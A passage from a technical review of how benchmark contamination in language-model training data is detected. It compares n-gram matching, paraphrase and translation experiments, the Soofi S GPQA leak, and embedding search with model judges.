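A copy can escape these rules with much less rewording than a full paraphrase. The table gives the fewest words that would have to change in the 52-word question for a copy to get past each rule listed. Each word counts as one token, and percentages are measured against the question.

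| Rule | Changed words needed |
|---|---|
| One run of 8 words | 6 |
| One run of 13 words | 4 |
| One run of 20 words | 2 |
| Over 70% of the 8-word runs | 2 |
| Over 40% of the 20-word runs | 1 |

In the last case, changing the 26th word is enough, because it leaves 13 of the 33 runs (39%) intact. Someone could do this by accident while editing a question for style. A 20-gram rule works better on long items, where one edit breaks a smaller share of the runs.

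These rules miss nearly all the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed as having the same underlying computation.

### How the flagged share moves with n and the threshold

Singh and colleagues tested four ways of scoring overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven models, whose training data they could search. All four look for runs of at least n tokens, but they convert the runs into a score between 0 and 1 differently. Suppose one web page contains the first ten words of the ducks question ("Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. She eats three") and an unrelated page contains "how much in dollars does she make every day at". With n = 8, and again treating words as tokens, the scores are as follows.

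| Metric | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Token match | Words that lie in any matching run | 20/52 = 38% |
| N-gram match | Matching 8-grams | 6/45 = 13% |
| Token extend | Like token match, but runs can grow past mismatches | 38% or more |
| Longest match | Words in the longest run only | 10/52 = 19% or more |

The first two metrics would be zero with n = 13. GPT-3's rule corresponds to flagging any question with a token match above zero, so with n = 8 it would flag this one, even though neither page contains enough information to solve it.

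The choice of n also has a large effect on how many items match in real benchmarks. In PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, 67.9% of items share an n-gram with Llama 1's training data at n = 8, but only 33.8% do at n = 10. PIQA's items are short, so requiring two more tokens rules out many matches. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) also found that overlap varies by dataset and concluded that a sensible n depends on the length of the test items. With a threshold of zero, OpenAI's researchers flagged around 90% of PIQA and DROP for GPT-3. A DROP item includes a passage, which can trigger a match if it is also on the web, even if the question isn't.

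No flagged share is correct in itself, so Singh and colleagues looked for the rule whose flagged items make the most difference to the score. They define the estimated performance gain as

EPG = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean subset

and divide it by its standard error to see whether it stands out from noise. A rule that flags many harmless items removes them from the clean subset without lowering the score there, so its EPG stays small. They prefer n = 8 over 10, 13 or 20 on nearly every benchmark, because longer runs left items in the clean subset on which the models still had an advantage. Requiring a run to occur more than once in the training data had the same drawback.

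Longest match performed best, finding a significant EPG for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other metrics. It was also the only metric to find a significant EPG for GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and MBPP. This is probably because the other metrics add up scattered matching fragments, and word problems contain many phrases, like "to make every square inch of the", that also appear in unrelated documents. On TriviaQA with one model family, the two metrics that skip normalization did better than the two that use it.

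The best thresholds were much lower than those of PaLM and Llama 2. With longest match and the Llama 1 models, they ranged from about 5% of an item's tokens on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, to about 20% on MATH. They varied little between models on the same benchmark but a lot between benchmarks, so a single threshold will be wrong for most benchmarks. Allowing mismatches made almost no difference, because the scores rose but the items stayed in nearly the same order. Only substituted words count as allowed mismatches, so an inserted or deleted word still ends the run.

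A rule could score well on EPG by flagging easy items. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that their evidence is correlational. One of their GSM8K examples asks how many wheels are left over after Henry assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The training data contains "cars and 73 motorcycles" with a different number of cars. The two larger Llama 1 models answered correctly and the two smaller ones didn't, and the researchers think it unlikely that the match is a false positive. That seems hard to justify, since the fragment doesn't help with the arithmetic and larger models get more word problems right anyway. EPG also can't be used to evaluate a rule that flags almost everything, because too few unflagged items remain for comparison.

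Training a second model without the flagged documents gives better evidence. MultiSynt/MT did this and found no consistent advantage for either model. The matches may have been harmless or too few to affect the scores, or the filter may have missed the texts that help.

### The case for matching strings

With an index, the program looks up a training document's n-grams in a table instead of comparing the document with every test item, so the work grows mainly with the size of the training data. A model judge, by contrast, has to read every pair it assesses.

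String matching is also easy to reuse. *FLUX* (2026), by a different team, ran decon on about 62 million training documents and nine benchmarks, and found 243 documents to remove, which overlapped with 517 test items. Another group can repeat such a scan if it has the same files, tool version and settings, which is why the Olmo team publishes its settings. GPT-4's rule is harder to reproduce because it uses three random excerpts, so a partial copy may be missed in one run and caught in the next.

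The strongest argument for string matching is that anyone can check a match by reading the two passages side by side. About 172,000 of the K2 Team's 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so they were near-exact copies. String matching also finds large leaks that nobody had noticed. The Olmo team found complete validation and test sets in its late-stage training data. Some came from Flan, a public collection of benchmark items inserted into templates to make instructions. The items were word for word the same, with only the template text in between.

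## Paraphrases and translations

A paraphrase of a test item asks the same question in different words and has the same answer. Of the texts that string matching misses, paraphrases give the strongest reason to count an item as already seen. The original ducks question would hardly be new to a student who had practiced on the reworded one. Yang and colleagues call both paraphrases and translations "rephrased samples".

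### Same question, same answer

Small edits can turn a paraphrase into a different question. Dropping the muffins from the ducks problem changes the answer, because Janet then sells 13 eggs for $26, but dropping only the words "for breakfast" does not. Adding a condition can also change the answer. TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, includes a question about the age at which you can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows an automatic rewrite that added "In the United States", which made that answer wrong.

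Training text that adds a hint to a test question is harder to classify. MMLU includes a question about which meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich. Yang and colleagues found the same question in the Flan collection, after a passage that lists corned beef among the ingredients. An audit should count this text as a match because it links the question to its answer, even though it would be a poor replacement for the test item, since anyone who can read the passage can answer it.

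Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change the letter of the right answer. The reordered question is still a paraphrase if "same answer" means the same text rather than the same letter. Models are sensitive to the order, though. Sun and colleagues reordered MMLU's options for ten models that showed no sign of having trained on the benchmark. On average, a model's answers to 19% of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

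A translation keeps the question and answer but replaces nearly every word, so it usually counts as a paraphrase. However, it can only help a model that handles both languages, and translating some items changes what they test. BLiMP, for example, tests English grammar by pairing each grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and a German version of such a pair would no longer test English grammar.

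### Training on reworded test questions

Yang and colleagues made their samples by having a strong model such as GPT-4 reword each test question, then running a contamination check such as n-gram overlap on the result. If the check flagged the new version, they had the model reword the question again, up to a fixed number of attempts. For MMLU, they also varied the format of large numbers and swapped abbreviations for full terms, since both can trigger a match. For the HumanEval programming problems, they changed the names, style and implementation, and also translated the Python code into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java.

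They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the reworded MMLU test set for 16 epochs (passes through the data). They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on reworded GSM8K questions, and they fine-tuned CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, on reworded HumanEval problems. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter models' scores on the original benchmarks. Training on the exact test questions raised every score to 100%, so the last column gives each gain from training on reworded questions as a share of the largest possible gain.

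| Benchmark | Training text | Before | After | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English paraphrase, options reworded too | 54.8% | 85.9% | 69% |
| MMLU | English paraphrase, options unchanged | 54.8% | 89.9% | 78% |
| MMLU | Chinese translation, options included | 54.8% | 80.9% | 58% |
| MMLU | Chinese translation, options unchanged | 54.8% | 93.7% | 86% |
| GSM8K | English paraphrase | 28.7% | 95.3% | 93% |
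| HumanEval | Rewritten Python | 36.0% | 81.1% | 70% |
| HumanEval | Translation into C | 36.0% | 48.2% | 19% |
| HumanEval | Translation into five languages | 36.0% | 67.1% | 49% |

Judging by HumanEval scores alone, the retrained CodeLlama was better at programming than GPT-4, which scored 67.0%. The test conditions on MMLU and GSM8K even favored the original models, because their prompts included five worked examples before each question and the retrained models' prompts included none.

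Leaving MMLU's options unchanged added 4 points to the English result and almost 13 to the Chinese one. The model had probably learned to recognize the text of the right option, which also appeared in the test. The 85.9% is therefore the better measure of the effect of training on fully paraphrased items.

Some of these gains could come from ordinary practice, since the experiment has no comparison group trained on fresh questions of the same kind. That is more plausible for GSM8K, where the problems resemble each other, than for MMLU, where the 57 subjects range from abstract algebra to professional psychology. Learning the answer to one MMLU question rarely provides the fact needed to answer another.

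### Exposure in another language

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested translations more thoroughly in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They used Llama 3 8B to translate three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, MathQA and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), into seven languages. They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on the translations, with a separate copy of each model for each benchmark and language, and tested all 42 copies in English.

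| Model and benchmark | Clean model | Lowest score after translated exposure | Highest score after translated exposure | After training on the English original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MMLU | 63.8% | 65.3% (German) | 80.6% (Spanish) | 98.0% |
| Qwen1.5, MMLU | 60.1% | 62.0% (Korean) | 77.5% (Spanish) | 97.9% |
| Llama 3, MathQA | 42.0% | 81.7% (Korean) | 95.1% (French) | 97.8% |
| Qwen1.5, MathQA | 39.0% | 77.0% (Japanese) | 90.4% (French) | 95.6% |
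| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | 60.8% | 46.2% (Korean) | 79.9% (Italian) | 91.6% |
| Qwen1.5, ARC-Challenge | 64.2% | 52.6% (Korean) | 84.0% (Chinese) | 97.0% |

Yao and colleagues describe the improvement on MMLU as a consistent 5–10%, but their results range from 1.4 to 17.4 points. On ARC-Challenge, half of the 14 copies did worse than the clean model, which they attribute to poor translations. MathQA shows by far the largest effect. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because models memorize arithmetic more easily than reasoning in words. Another likely reason is that the numbers in a MathQA problem are the same in every language, so a translated copy shares a good deal of text with the original.

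Models generally transferred what they learned in European languages to English better than what they learned in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, which they can't separate with their data. European languages may share more word fragments with English, or models may represent concepts in those languages more like they do in English.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions in Arabic. All four models became more accurate on the English MMLU with each increase in Arabic test questions. Mistral 7B gained the most, going from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B the least, from 55.3% to 58.1%. Gemma 3 1B went from 22.0% to 28.4%, but guessing gives 25%, so its gain is hard to interpret. Familiarity with the question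 format is unlikely to explain the gains, because the models trained without the Arabic questions had also seen English questions in the same format.

Results on XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, were mixed, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure. XQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so a model gains less from having seen the question. In both studies, checks for signs of memorized English text missed most of the exposure through translation.

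Contamination can also pass from an English benchmark to its translation. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) surveys benchmarks by language and finds that 56% of its dataset-language pairs rely on translated content and that about 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset. If a language's only dataset is a translation and a model has memorized the English original, nobody has good evidence of what the model can do in that language.

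### Rewordings in real training data

All of these experiments deliberately trained models on test questions, and Yang and colleagues made 16 passes over a whole test set. A developer who accidentally collects a few reworded questions trains on them perhaps once, among trillions of other tokens. The experiments show that a model can benefit from training on paraphrases, but they provide little evidence of how much accidental exposure raises a score.

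But rewordings also get into training data by accident. Besides the reworded HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 18.9% of HumanEval in a 4 GB sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, and 8.5% in a 16 GB sample of RedPajama. MathInstruct, a fine-tuning set, had rewordings of 769 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, and MATH's own training set had rewordings of 79. For example, one test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one training problem is to find how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

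These counts come from a GPT-4 judge, and not every match is a strict paraphrase. One HumanEval problem requires a function that converts a number to a base below 10. The matching function in RedPajama handles bases up to 16, so it covers the test item as a special case.

These finds only partly answer the objection, because they show that reworded test questions get into training data unintentionally, sometimes in large numbers, but not how this affects scores. Sun and colleagues came closer to a realistic level of exposure in one experiment, where the benchmark appeared once in training, mixed with 20,000 unrelated examples. Accuracy still rose in the vast majority of cases. But the experiment used the original wording, and the benchmark made up a far larger share of the data than it would in pretraining.

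### The Soofi S incident

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report that they deliberately included paraphrased benchmark questions in its training data. The dataset, called QA-base, was meant to hold only reworded questions from the training parts of 25 standard benchmarks, in both languages. It made up about 0.05% of the second-phase training data. They compare it to similar material in the data for Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

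Shortly after the release, outsiders found reworded questions from GPQA, including its Diamond subset, in the published dataset, both in English and in machine-translated German. GPQA has no training split, but its test questions are stored on Hugging Face under the default label "train", so the consortium's program, which selected data by label, included them. An audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Of the four, the consortium had used only GPQA to evaluate Soofi S.

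Nobody had noticed the leak during training. The GPQA-Diamond score rose by 11.1 points over the second phase, from 32.3% to 43.4%, without a jump when the leaked questions appeared in the training data. The gain didn't look unusual, because HumanEval rose by 18.3 points over the same period and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. Droste and colleagues conclude that heavily diluted paraphrases inflate a score slowly, which looks just like real progress.

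It is unknown how much of the 11.1 points came from the leak, because no second model was trained without it. The closest comparison is Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally beat it by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. The lead is only about 1 point on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and on ARC-Challenge. A leak would produce this pattern, but GPQA-Diamond has just 198 questions, so chance could account for several points of the gap.

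The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison. It also withdrew a group of held-out tests that included GPQA, and published a corrected QA-base without the four benchmarks. It now checks each data source against a list of approved training parts and screens the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with its tests.

The list would have prevented this leak, but the n-gram screen probably wouldn't have, because the leaked questions had already been paraphrased when they reached the final mixture. Developers who make their own paraphrases could run the screen on the source questions first, while the original wording is intact. That would also catch some near-copies of test questions in correctly labeled training splits, like those in MATH.

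Members of the consortium told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. That is fair, because the same mistake in a closed dataset would probably have gone unnoticed, and the GPQA score would still be in the tables.

### Rewording an old benchmark

New benchmarks are expensive. Sun and colleagues report that the 448 questions in GPQA cost over $120,000 to write. Having a language model reword an old benchmark costs less, but if a paraphrase in the training data counts as having seen the test item, the result isn't new to a model that trained on the original.

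Sun and colleagues tested this with 20 ways of updating a benchmark, across ten models and five benchmarks. Sixteen of the methods keep the meaning, for instance by swapping in synonyms, translating the question or combining several changes. The other four have a model write new questions based on the old ones. The researchers started with 14 models and kept the ten that passed three contamination checks on every benchmark. They then deliberately contaminated these models, either with the single mixed pass described above or with three passes over the benchmark alone.

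They scored each method on two measures. Let M be a clean model and M′ the same model after training on the original benchmark D, and let D′ be the updated benchmark. Then v(M, D) is the list of M's right and wrong results on D, and diff is the share of questions on which two such lists disagree.

fidelity = 1 − diff(v(M, D), v(M, D′))

resistance = 1 − diff(v(M, D′), v(M′, D′))

Fidelity is high if the update doesn't change a clean model's results. Resistance is high if training on the old benchmark doesn't change the results on the new one. Both measures compare results question by question because an overall score can stay the same while many individual results change. If a clean model gets only questions 1 and 2 of five right before the update, and only questions 4 and 5 after it, it scores 40% both times, but the update's fidelity is 0.2.

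The table shows results for MMLU and for RepliQA, a benchmark about invented people and places that none of the models could have known. The resistance figures are for three passes over the benchmark.

| Update | Fidelity, MMLU | Resistance, MMLU | Resistance, RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.597 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.688 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.597 |
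| Translation into French | 0.801 | 0.863 | 0.948 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 | 0.959 |
| MPA, a combination of several rewrites | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.803 |
| New questions in the same style | 0.696 | 0.893 | – |
| New questions on basic facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.965 | – |

None of the 16 meaning-preserving methods had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged version on all five benchmarks. The heavier rewrites helped on some benchmarks but were less faithful to the original questions, as when one of them, MPA, distorted the voting question.

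The RepliQA column is the easiest to interpret. Its fidelity is above 0.95 for every method, probably because a clean model answers almost every question wrong, however it is worded. Nearly all the changes after training must therefore be memorized answers, which affected about 40% of the questions. Translating the questions into Chinese and back did not change that figure.

Resistance is a less precise measure on MMLU, because it counts changes in both directions and fine-tuning shifts some answers for unrelated reasons. Even with new questions in the same style, about 11% of the results changed, compared with 15% on the unchanged benchmark. A rewording could therefore probably lower the share of changed results by only a few points, and most of the rewordings lowered it by about one point or less.

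Translation blocked nearly all of the memorized answers on RepliQA but almost none on MMLU, possibly because MMLU's multiple-choice options let a model recognize an answer that it couldn't produce by itself in another language. If so, a translated benchmark with open-ended questions may be a real improvement on a leaked original, although a model that had trained more on the original might still be able to give the memorized answers in the new language.

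Sun and colleagues tested the methods that write new questions on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and these methods had significantly higher resistance on both. However, the old answer key no longer applies, and the new answers come from the model that wrote the questions. The difficulty can also change. For example, an ARC-Challenge question about the products of the reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide became one about how this reaction's products compare with those of other acid-base reactions. Someone has to check every such question by hand, which cancels much of the work saved by having a model write them. Yang and colleagues recommend new questions that are used only once, as in weekly programming contests.

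## Finding same-meaning text with embeddings and model judges

Paraphrases and translations share few runs of words with the original, so an auditor has to compare meanings instead of strings to find them. Usually, an embedding search first finds the training texts most similar to each test item, and a model judge (a language model instructed to compare two texts) then classifies which of them count as the same.

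### Embedding search

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The neural network that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Qwen3-embedding-8b, which *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) applies to research proposals, gives each text 4,096 numbers. A program compares two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

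cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would each have length 5, and their similarity would be (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) would be 0 with (4, −3) and 1 with (6, 8), which points in the same direction.

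The auditor embeds the test items and training texts with the same model, then keeps either the k nearest training texts for each item or every text above a similarity threshold. The auditor must first cut long documents into pieces, because one embedding of a whole blog post carries little information about a question quoted in the middle. Spiesberger and colleagues used pieces of 50 to 2,048 tokens.

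An embedding search can miss even verbatim copies. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, checked a fine-tuning set built from tasks in CTIBench, a family of cybersecurity benchmarks. For the multiple-choice part, exact matching flagged 33.4% of the questions and embedding similarity only 13.5%. The embedding search therefore missed exact matches for at least 19.9% of the questions, possibly because the copies sat inside longer prompts. It makes sense to run both searches.

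### Why no single threshold works

Yang and colleagues measured how similar the questions within one MMLU subject are to each other. Different questions in abstract algebra are often so similar that a similarity threshold of 0.4 would flag many of them as copies. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra, but in sociology it would miss rewordings of the test questions.

Other narrow fields have the same problem. Embedding similarity matched 28% of the 500 questions in CyberMetric-500, another cybersecurity benchmark, to texts in Tülu 3, a general fine-tuning set. A model judge confirmed only three of the 500 questions (0.6%). Weerawardhena and colleagues suggest the gap arises because security texts share a specialized vocabulary and embedding models have seen too little of it to make fine distinctions.

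A threshold doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another either. On HumanEval, Yang and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.9 for embeddings from CodeLlama and 0.6 for those from a small model built for search.

Sometimes a text with a different meaning is closer to the test item than a true equivalent is, so any similarity threshold that accepts the equivalent also accepts the other text. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) searched a collection of 117,088 competition problems and variants for disguised versions of 500 problems. The collection also contained decoys that kept a problem's wording but changed its mathematics. In one case, a decoy with one flipped inequality had a similarity of 0.860 to the original, while a true equivalent with renamed variables had 0.821 and came fourth.

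The table shows how often the true equivalent came first or in the top ten.

| Embedding model | Light disguise, first | Light disguise, top ten | Heavy disguise, first | Heavy disguise, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12.2% | 97.6% | 0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | 8.6% | 95.2% | 0% | 21.0% |

This is close to a worst case, because ordinary training data has no planted decoys. But text much like the decoys also occurs without being planted, such as the ducks problem with 20 eggs instead of 16.

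These problems come from *MathNet* (2026), which tested more models on 15,000 problems. The best models ranked a true equivalent first only about 5% of the time, but one of them ranked it in the top ten 84% of the time. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (2026) reports that extra training on mathematics raised the share of equivalents ranked first from 17.0% to 27.2% on a different set of statements. An auditor's choice of embedding model therefore affects how much contamination the audit finds, and checking only the nearest text misses most of it.

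### Retrieval followed by a judge

The two-step method deals with this by using similarity only to choose candidates. For each test item, Yang and colleagues' LLM decontaminator retrieves the k most similar training texts. It then gives each one, paired with the test item, to a strong model such as GPT-4, which answers "True" if the training text might be a rewording and "False" if not.

The judge can only find duplicates among the k nearest texts it is given. Yang and colleagues used k = 1 for some of their searches, including the one that found 21 reworded HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data, the nearest text was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, well under half the share they found when they checked 100 texts per training dataset.

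To test the method, Yang and colleagues put together sets of 200 pairs. Half of each set paired a test question with its own rewording or translation, and the other half were random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pairs that are true matches) with recall R (the share of true matches that the method flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A method that flagged every pair would score 0.67 on these sets. The English and multilingual embedding models in the table use a threshold of 0.5 on the MMLU subjects.

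| Method | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, in Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, in Chinese | HumanEval, reworded | HumanEval, in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.111 | 0.985 | – | – |
| Search plus judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

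The 10-gram overlap scores of zero are partly due to the rewriting instructions, which ruled out long repeated runs of words. The English embedding model's score of 0.179 means it found about ten of the 100 Chinese translations. The multilingual model found nearly all of them, but it found only about six of the 100 English rewordings of US history questions, and it isn't clear why. The judge was the only method that worked in every case. Its lowest score, 0.940, was on English rewordings of sociology questions.

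Random pairs are easy to reject, however. In a real audit, the judge is given only the nearest texts, which are the hardest to tell apart from duplicates. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) provide a harder test in *TRACER*, using 540 pairs of programming tasks that all have a similarity above 0.5. They labeled 29 pairs as functionally identical, 108 as nearly identical, 128 as sharing the same logic and 275 as unrelated. With the first three groups counted as contaminated, a similarity threshold tuned on separate pairs had an F1 of 0.58, which is worse than the 0.66 from flagging every pair.

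The paper's own method reached 0.92. Before the search, a model rewrites every task description in a standard style, which removes differences in format and length. Without this step, the F1 for sorting pairs into the four groups fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

### The judge's errors on Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues used the two-step method on a much larger scale. They embedded about 350 million pieces of text, totaling 260 GB. For each test item, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts from each of five training datasets. A Gemini model then judged either the 100 nearest texts or a random 100.

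The share of pairs that count as duplicates rises steeply with similarity. It is under 1% below a similarity of 0.35, climbs fastest between 0.4 and 0.7, and is still only 60–85% above 0.8. Telling duplicates apart from texts that are merely similar matters because fine-tuning on the merely similar ones brought little or no gain.

The accuracy of this curve depends on the judge's labels. The researchers checked the judge on 190 pairs they labeled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that state the same task. It did worst when the test item was a special case of the training problem. For CodeForces, it called 17% of these pairs merely related and 4% unrelated, and it got the direction of the relation wrong in others.

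The judge's false acceptance rate is harder to estimate. It accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs and 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs, but each figure comes from only about 20 pairs. With no errors in 23 CodeForces pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as 12%. For MBPP, the judge labeled 20 pairs ten times each, so 4.5% is nine labels out of 200, which could all have come from a single pair.

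### Why a good judge can be mostly wrong

A small rate of false acceptances does a lot of damage when true duplicates are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of other pairs. If a share p of all pairs are duplicates, the share of its flags that are right is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 pairs.

| Share of pairs that are duplicates | Duplicates flagged | Other pairs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
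|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 9% | 810 | 455 | 64% |
| 4 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 500 | 0.7% |

The first row is the mix in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The other two shares come from Spiesberger and colleagues, who collected roughly 13,000 judged pairs for each of their two coding benchmarks and found that 9% were duplicates. They also estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training texts are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. A judge that looks excellent at the first row's share of duplicates would be useless at the last row's share.

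Retrieval has to come first because it raises the share of duplicates among the pairs the judge checks. In the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP, about 40% of pairs are duplicates, and 92% of the judge's flags would be correct. However, the judge can't flag duplicates that retrieval misses.

The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming a 5% false-acceptance rate for every pair. Most pairs in a training set have nothing in common, and a judge rarely mistakes those for duplicates. In the Olmo 3 search, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were labeled duplicates, so the false-acceptance rate for those pairs must also be below 1%. But even at a rate of 0.5%, only about 7% of the flags in the last row would be correct.

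Another remedy is to add a second judge and count a pair only when both judges flag it. If both had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, 97% of the flags in the middle row would be right, but the judges would catch 81% of the duplicates instead of 90%. Spiesberger and colleagues used a second, stronger judge, but its prompt included the first judge's reasoning, with a warning that the reasoning might be wrong. The two judges' mistakes are therefore probably not independent, and the real improvement is likely smaller.

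### The prompt as the definition

The instructions given to a model judge determine what counts as a match. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a text in Olmo 3's training data as a match only if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, but each of their three prompts worded this rule differently.

| Prompt | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|
| MBPP | Whether both texts describe the same programming task, or the training task is harder and solving it would trivially solve the test task |
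| CodeForces | Whether exposure to the training problem "could help solve the test problem" |
| Second judge, both benchmarks | Whether the training problem gives significant insight needed for "a major part of the test problem" |

The MBPP prompt is closest to the definition. The CodeForces prompt is much broader, since a shared trick can help with a problem without being enough to solve it. It also requires a label such as "equivalent", "subset" or "related". A pair that shares a key insight fits the prompt's description of a match but gets the label "related", which doesn't count as a duplicate. The second judge's wording is also looser than the definition, because help with a major part of a problem may still leave the rest unsolved.

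In one MBPP match, the test problem is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the matching training text is a C-style function that multiplies by (4/3). In C, dividing the integer 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function's answer is a quarter too small. The pair still counts as a match because the judge's instructions for MBPP are to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

The other test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training problem asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The judge correctly labeled the test problem a special case of the training problem, but seeing the connection requires replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, and the training text doesn't mention that step. Whether the model had "already seen" the test problem depends on how hard that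 step is.

The potter problem, which has the same arithmetic as the ducks problem, would also get different verdicts depending on the judge's instructions. The CodeForces prompt tells the judge to strip away the story, so a problem about mugs would match one about eggs. A judge that looks for rewordings should reject the pair, since a story about a potter is not a rewording of one about ducks.

Di and colleagues ran the LLM decontaminator on their 540 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge. Every pair it flagged was contaminated according to their labels, but it found only 17% of the contaminated pairs, or about 45 of 265. It missed many of them because it looks for rewordings, and nearly half of the 265 pairs share only their logic. Even so, it was strict, since it flagged at most a third of the 137 pairs that were identical or nearly identical tasks.

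Their rules for a match are broader in that they count shared logic, but narrower in that a final step discards any pair in which one task is a basic operation that a single built-in function can do. This step removed 18.6% of the pairs the judge had flagged. Discarding them is reasonable, because such tasks are common in beginners' tutorials. But their own example of a functionally identical pair is two requests for the largest number in a list, and the prompt for the final step gives this same operation as an example of what to discard. Many MBPP problems are nearly as simple, so a similar filter could noticeably lower the contamination figures for that benchmark.

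People don't agree perfectly on these categories either. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An audit that reports a contamination rate should therefore publish the full prompt, with examples of pairs that count as contamination and pairs that don't.

### Cost and repeatability

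*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says embedding methods require a prohibitive amount of computation for large datasets, but that depends on the data and the budget. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed 260 GB, nearly all of it a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Embedding the full pretraining data would take roughly 200 days on the same GPUs, which is out of reach for most university groups but feasible for a company that trains models on thousands of GPUs. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data came to less than 5 GB, which would take under an hour at the same speed, so the computation required is no reason to skip it.

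The judge costs far more per comparison. Di and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would have cost $1,635.90 for the 171,654 pairs in their pool, or about one cent each. A stricter similarity cutoff reduced this to 13,489 pairs and $128.60, with no loss of accuracy. At a cent a pair, comparing MBPP's 257 test problems with all 350 million pieces of Olmo 3's data would cost around $900 million.

Repeating such an audit exactly is harder than repeating a string search. Rashid and Kellis ran the same embedding model, with identical weights, on two different services. The two versions of each embedding were almost the same (average similarity 0.995). But for heavily disguised problems, 18 of the 500 searches had the right answer in the top ten on only one service, and it was the same service in 17 of those 18. Small numerical differences can change which candidates reach the top ten when they are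 nearly tied.

Model judges vary more. Spiesberger and colleagues ran theirs at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the output differ between runs. Agreement between repeated runs, on the same scale as before, was 0.90 for MBPP and 0.78 for CodeForces. Results can vary even more between models. Rashid and Kellis gave three judges the same ten candidates and asked each to pick the true equivalent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best of the three on lightly disguised problems and the worst on heavily disguised ones. When the ten candidates from the Gemini search included the true equivalent of a heavily disguised problem, Haiku picked it about 5% of the time, compared with 44% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

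A model judge's failures can also go unnoticed. When Rashid and Kellis asked a third judge, GLM-5.2, to reason before answering, 63% of its responses stopped partway through, but their program could still extract answers from those responses. The researchers noticed the problem only because they had logged why each response ended, and they discarded those results.

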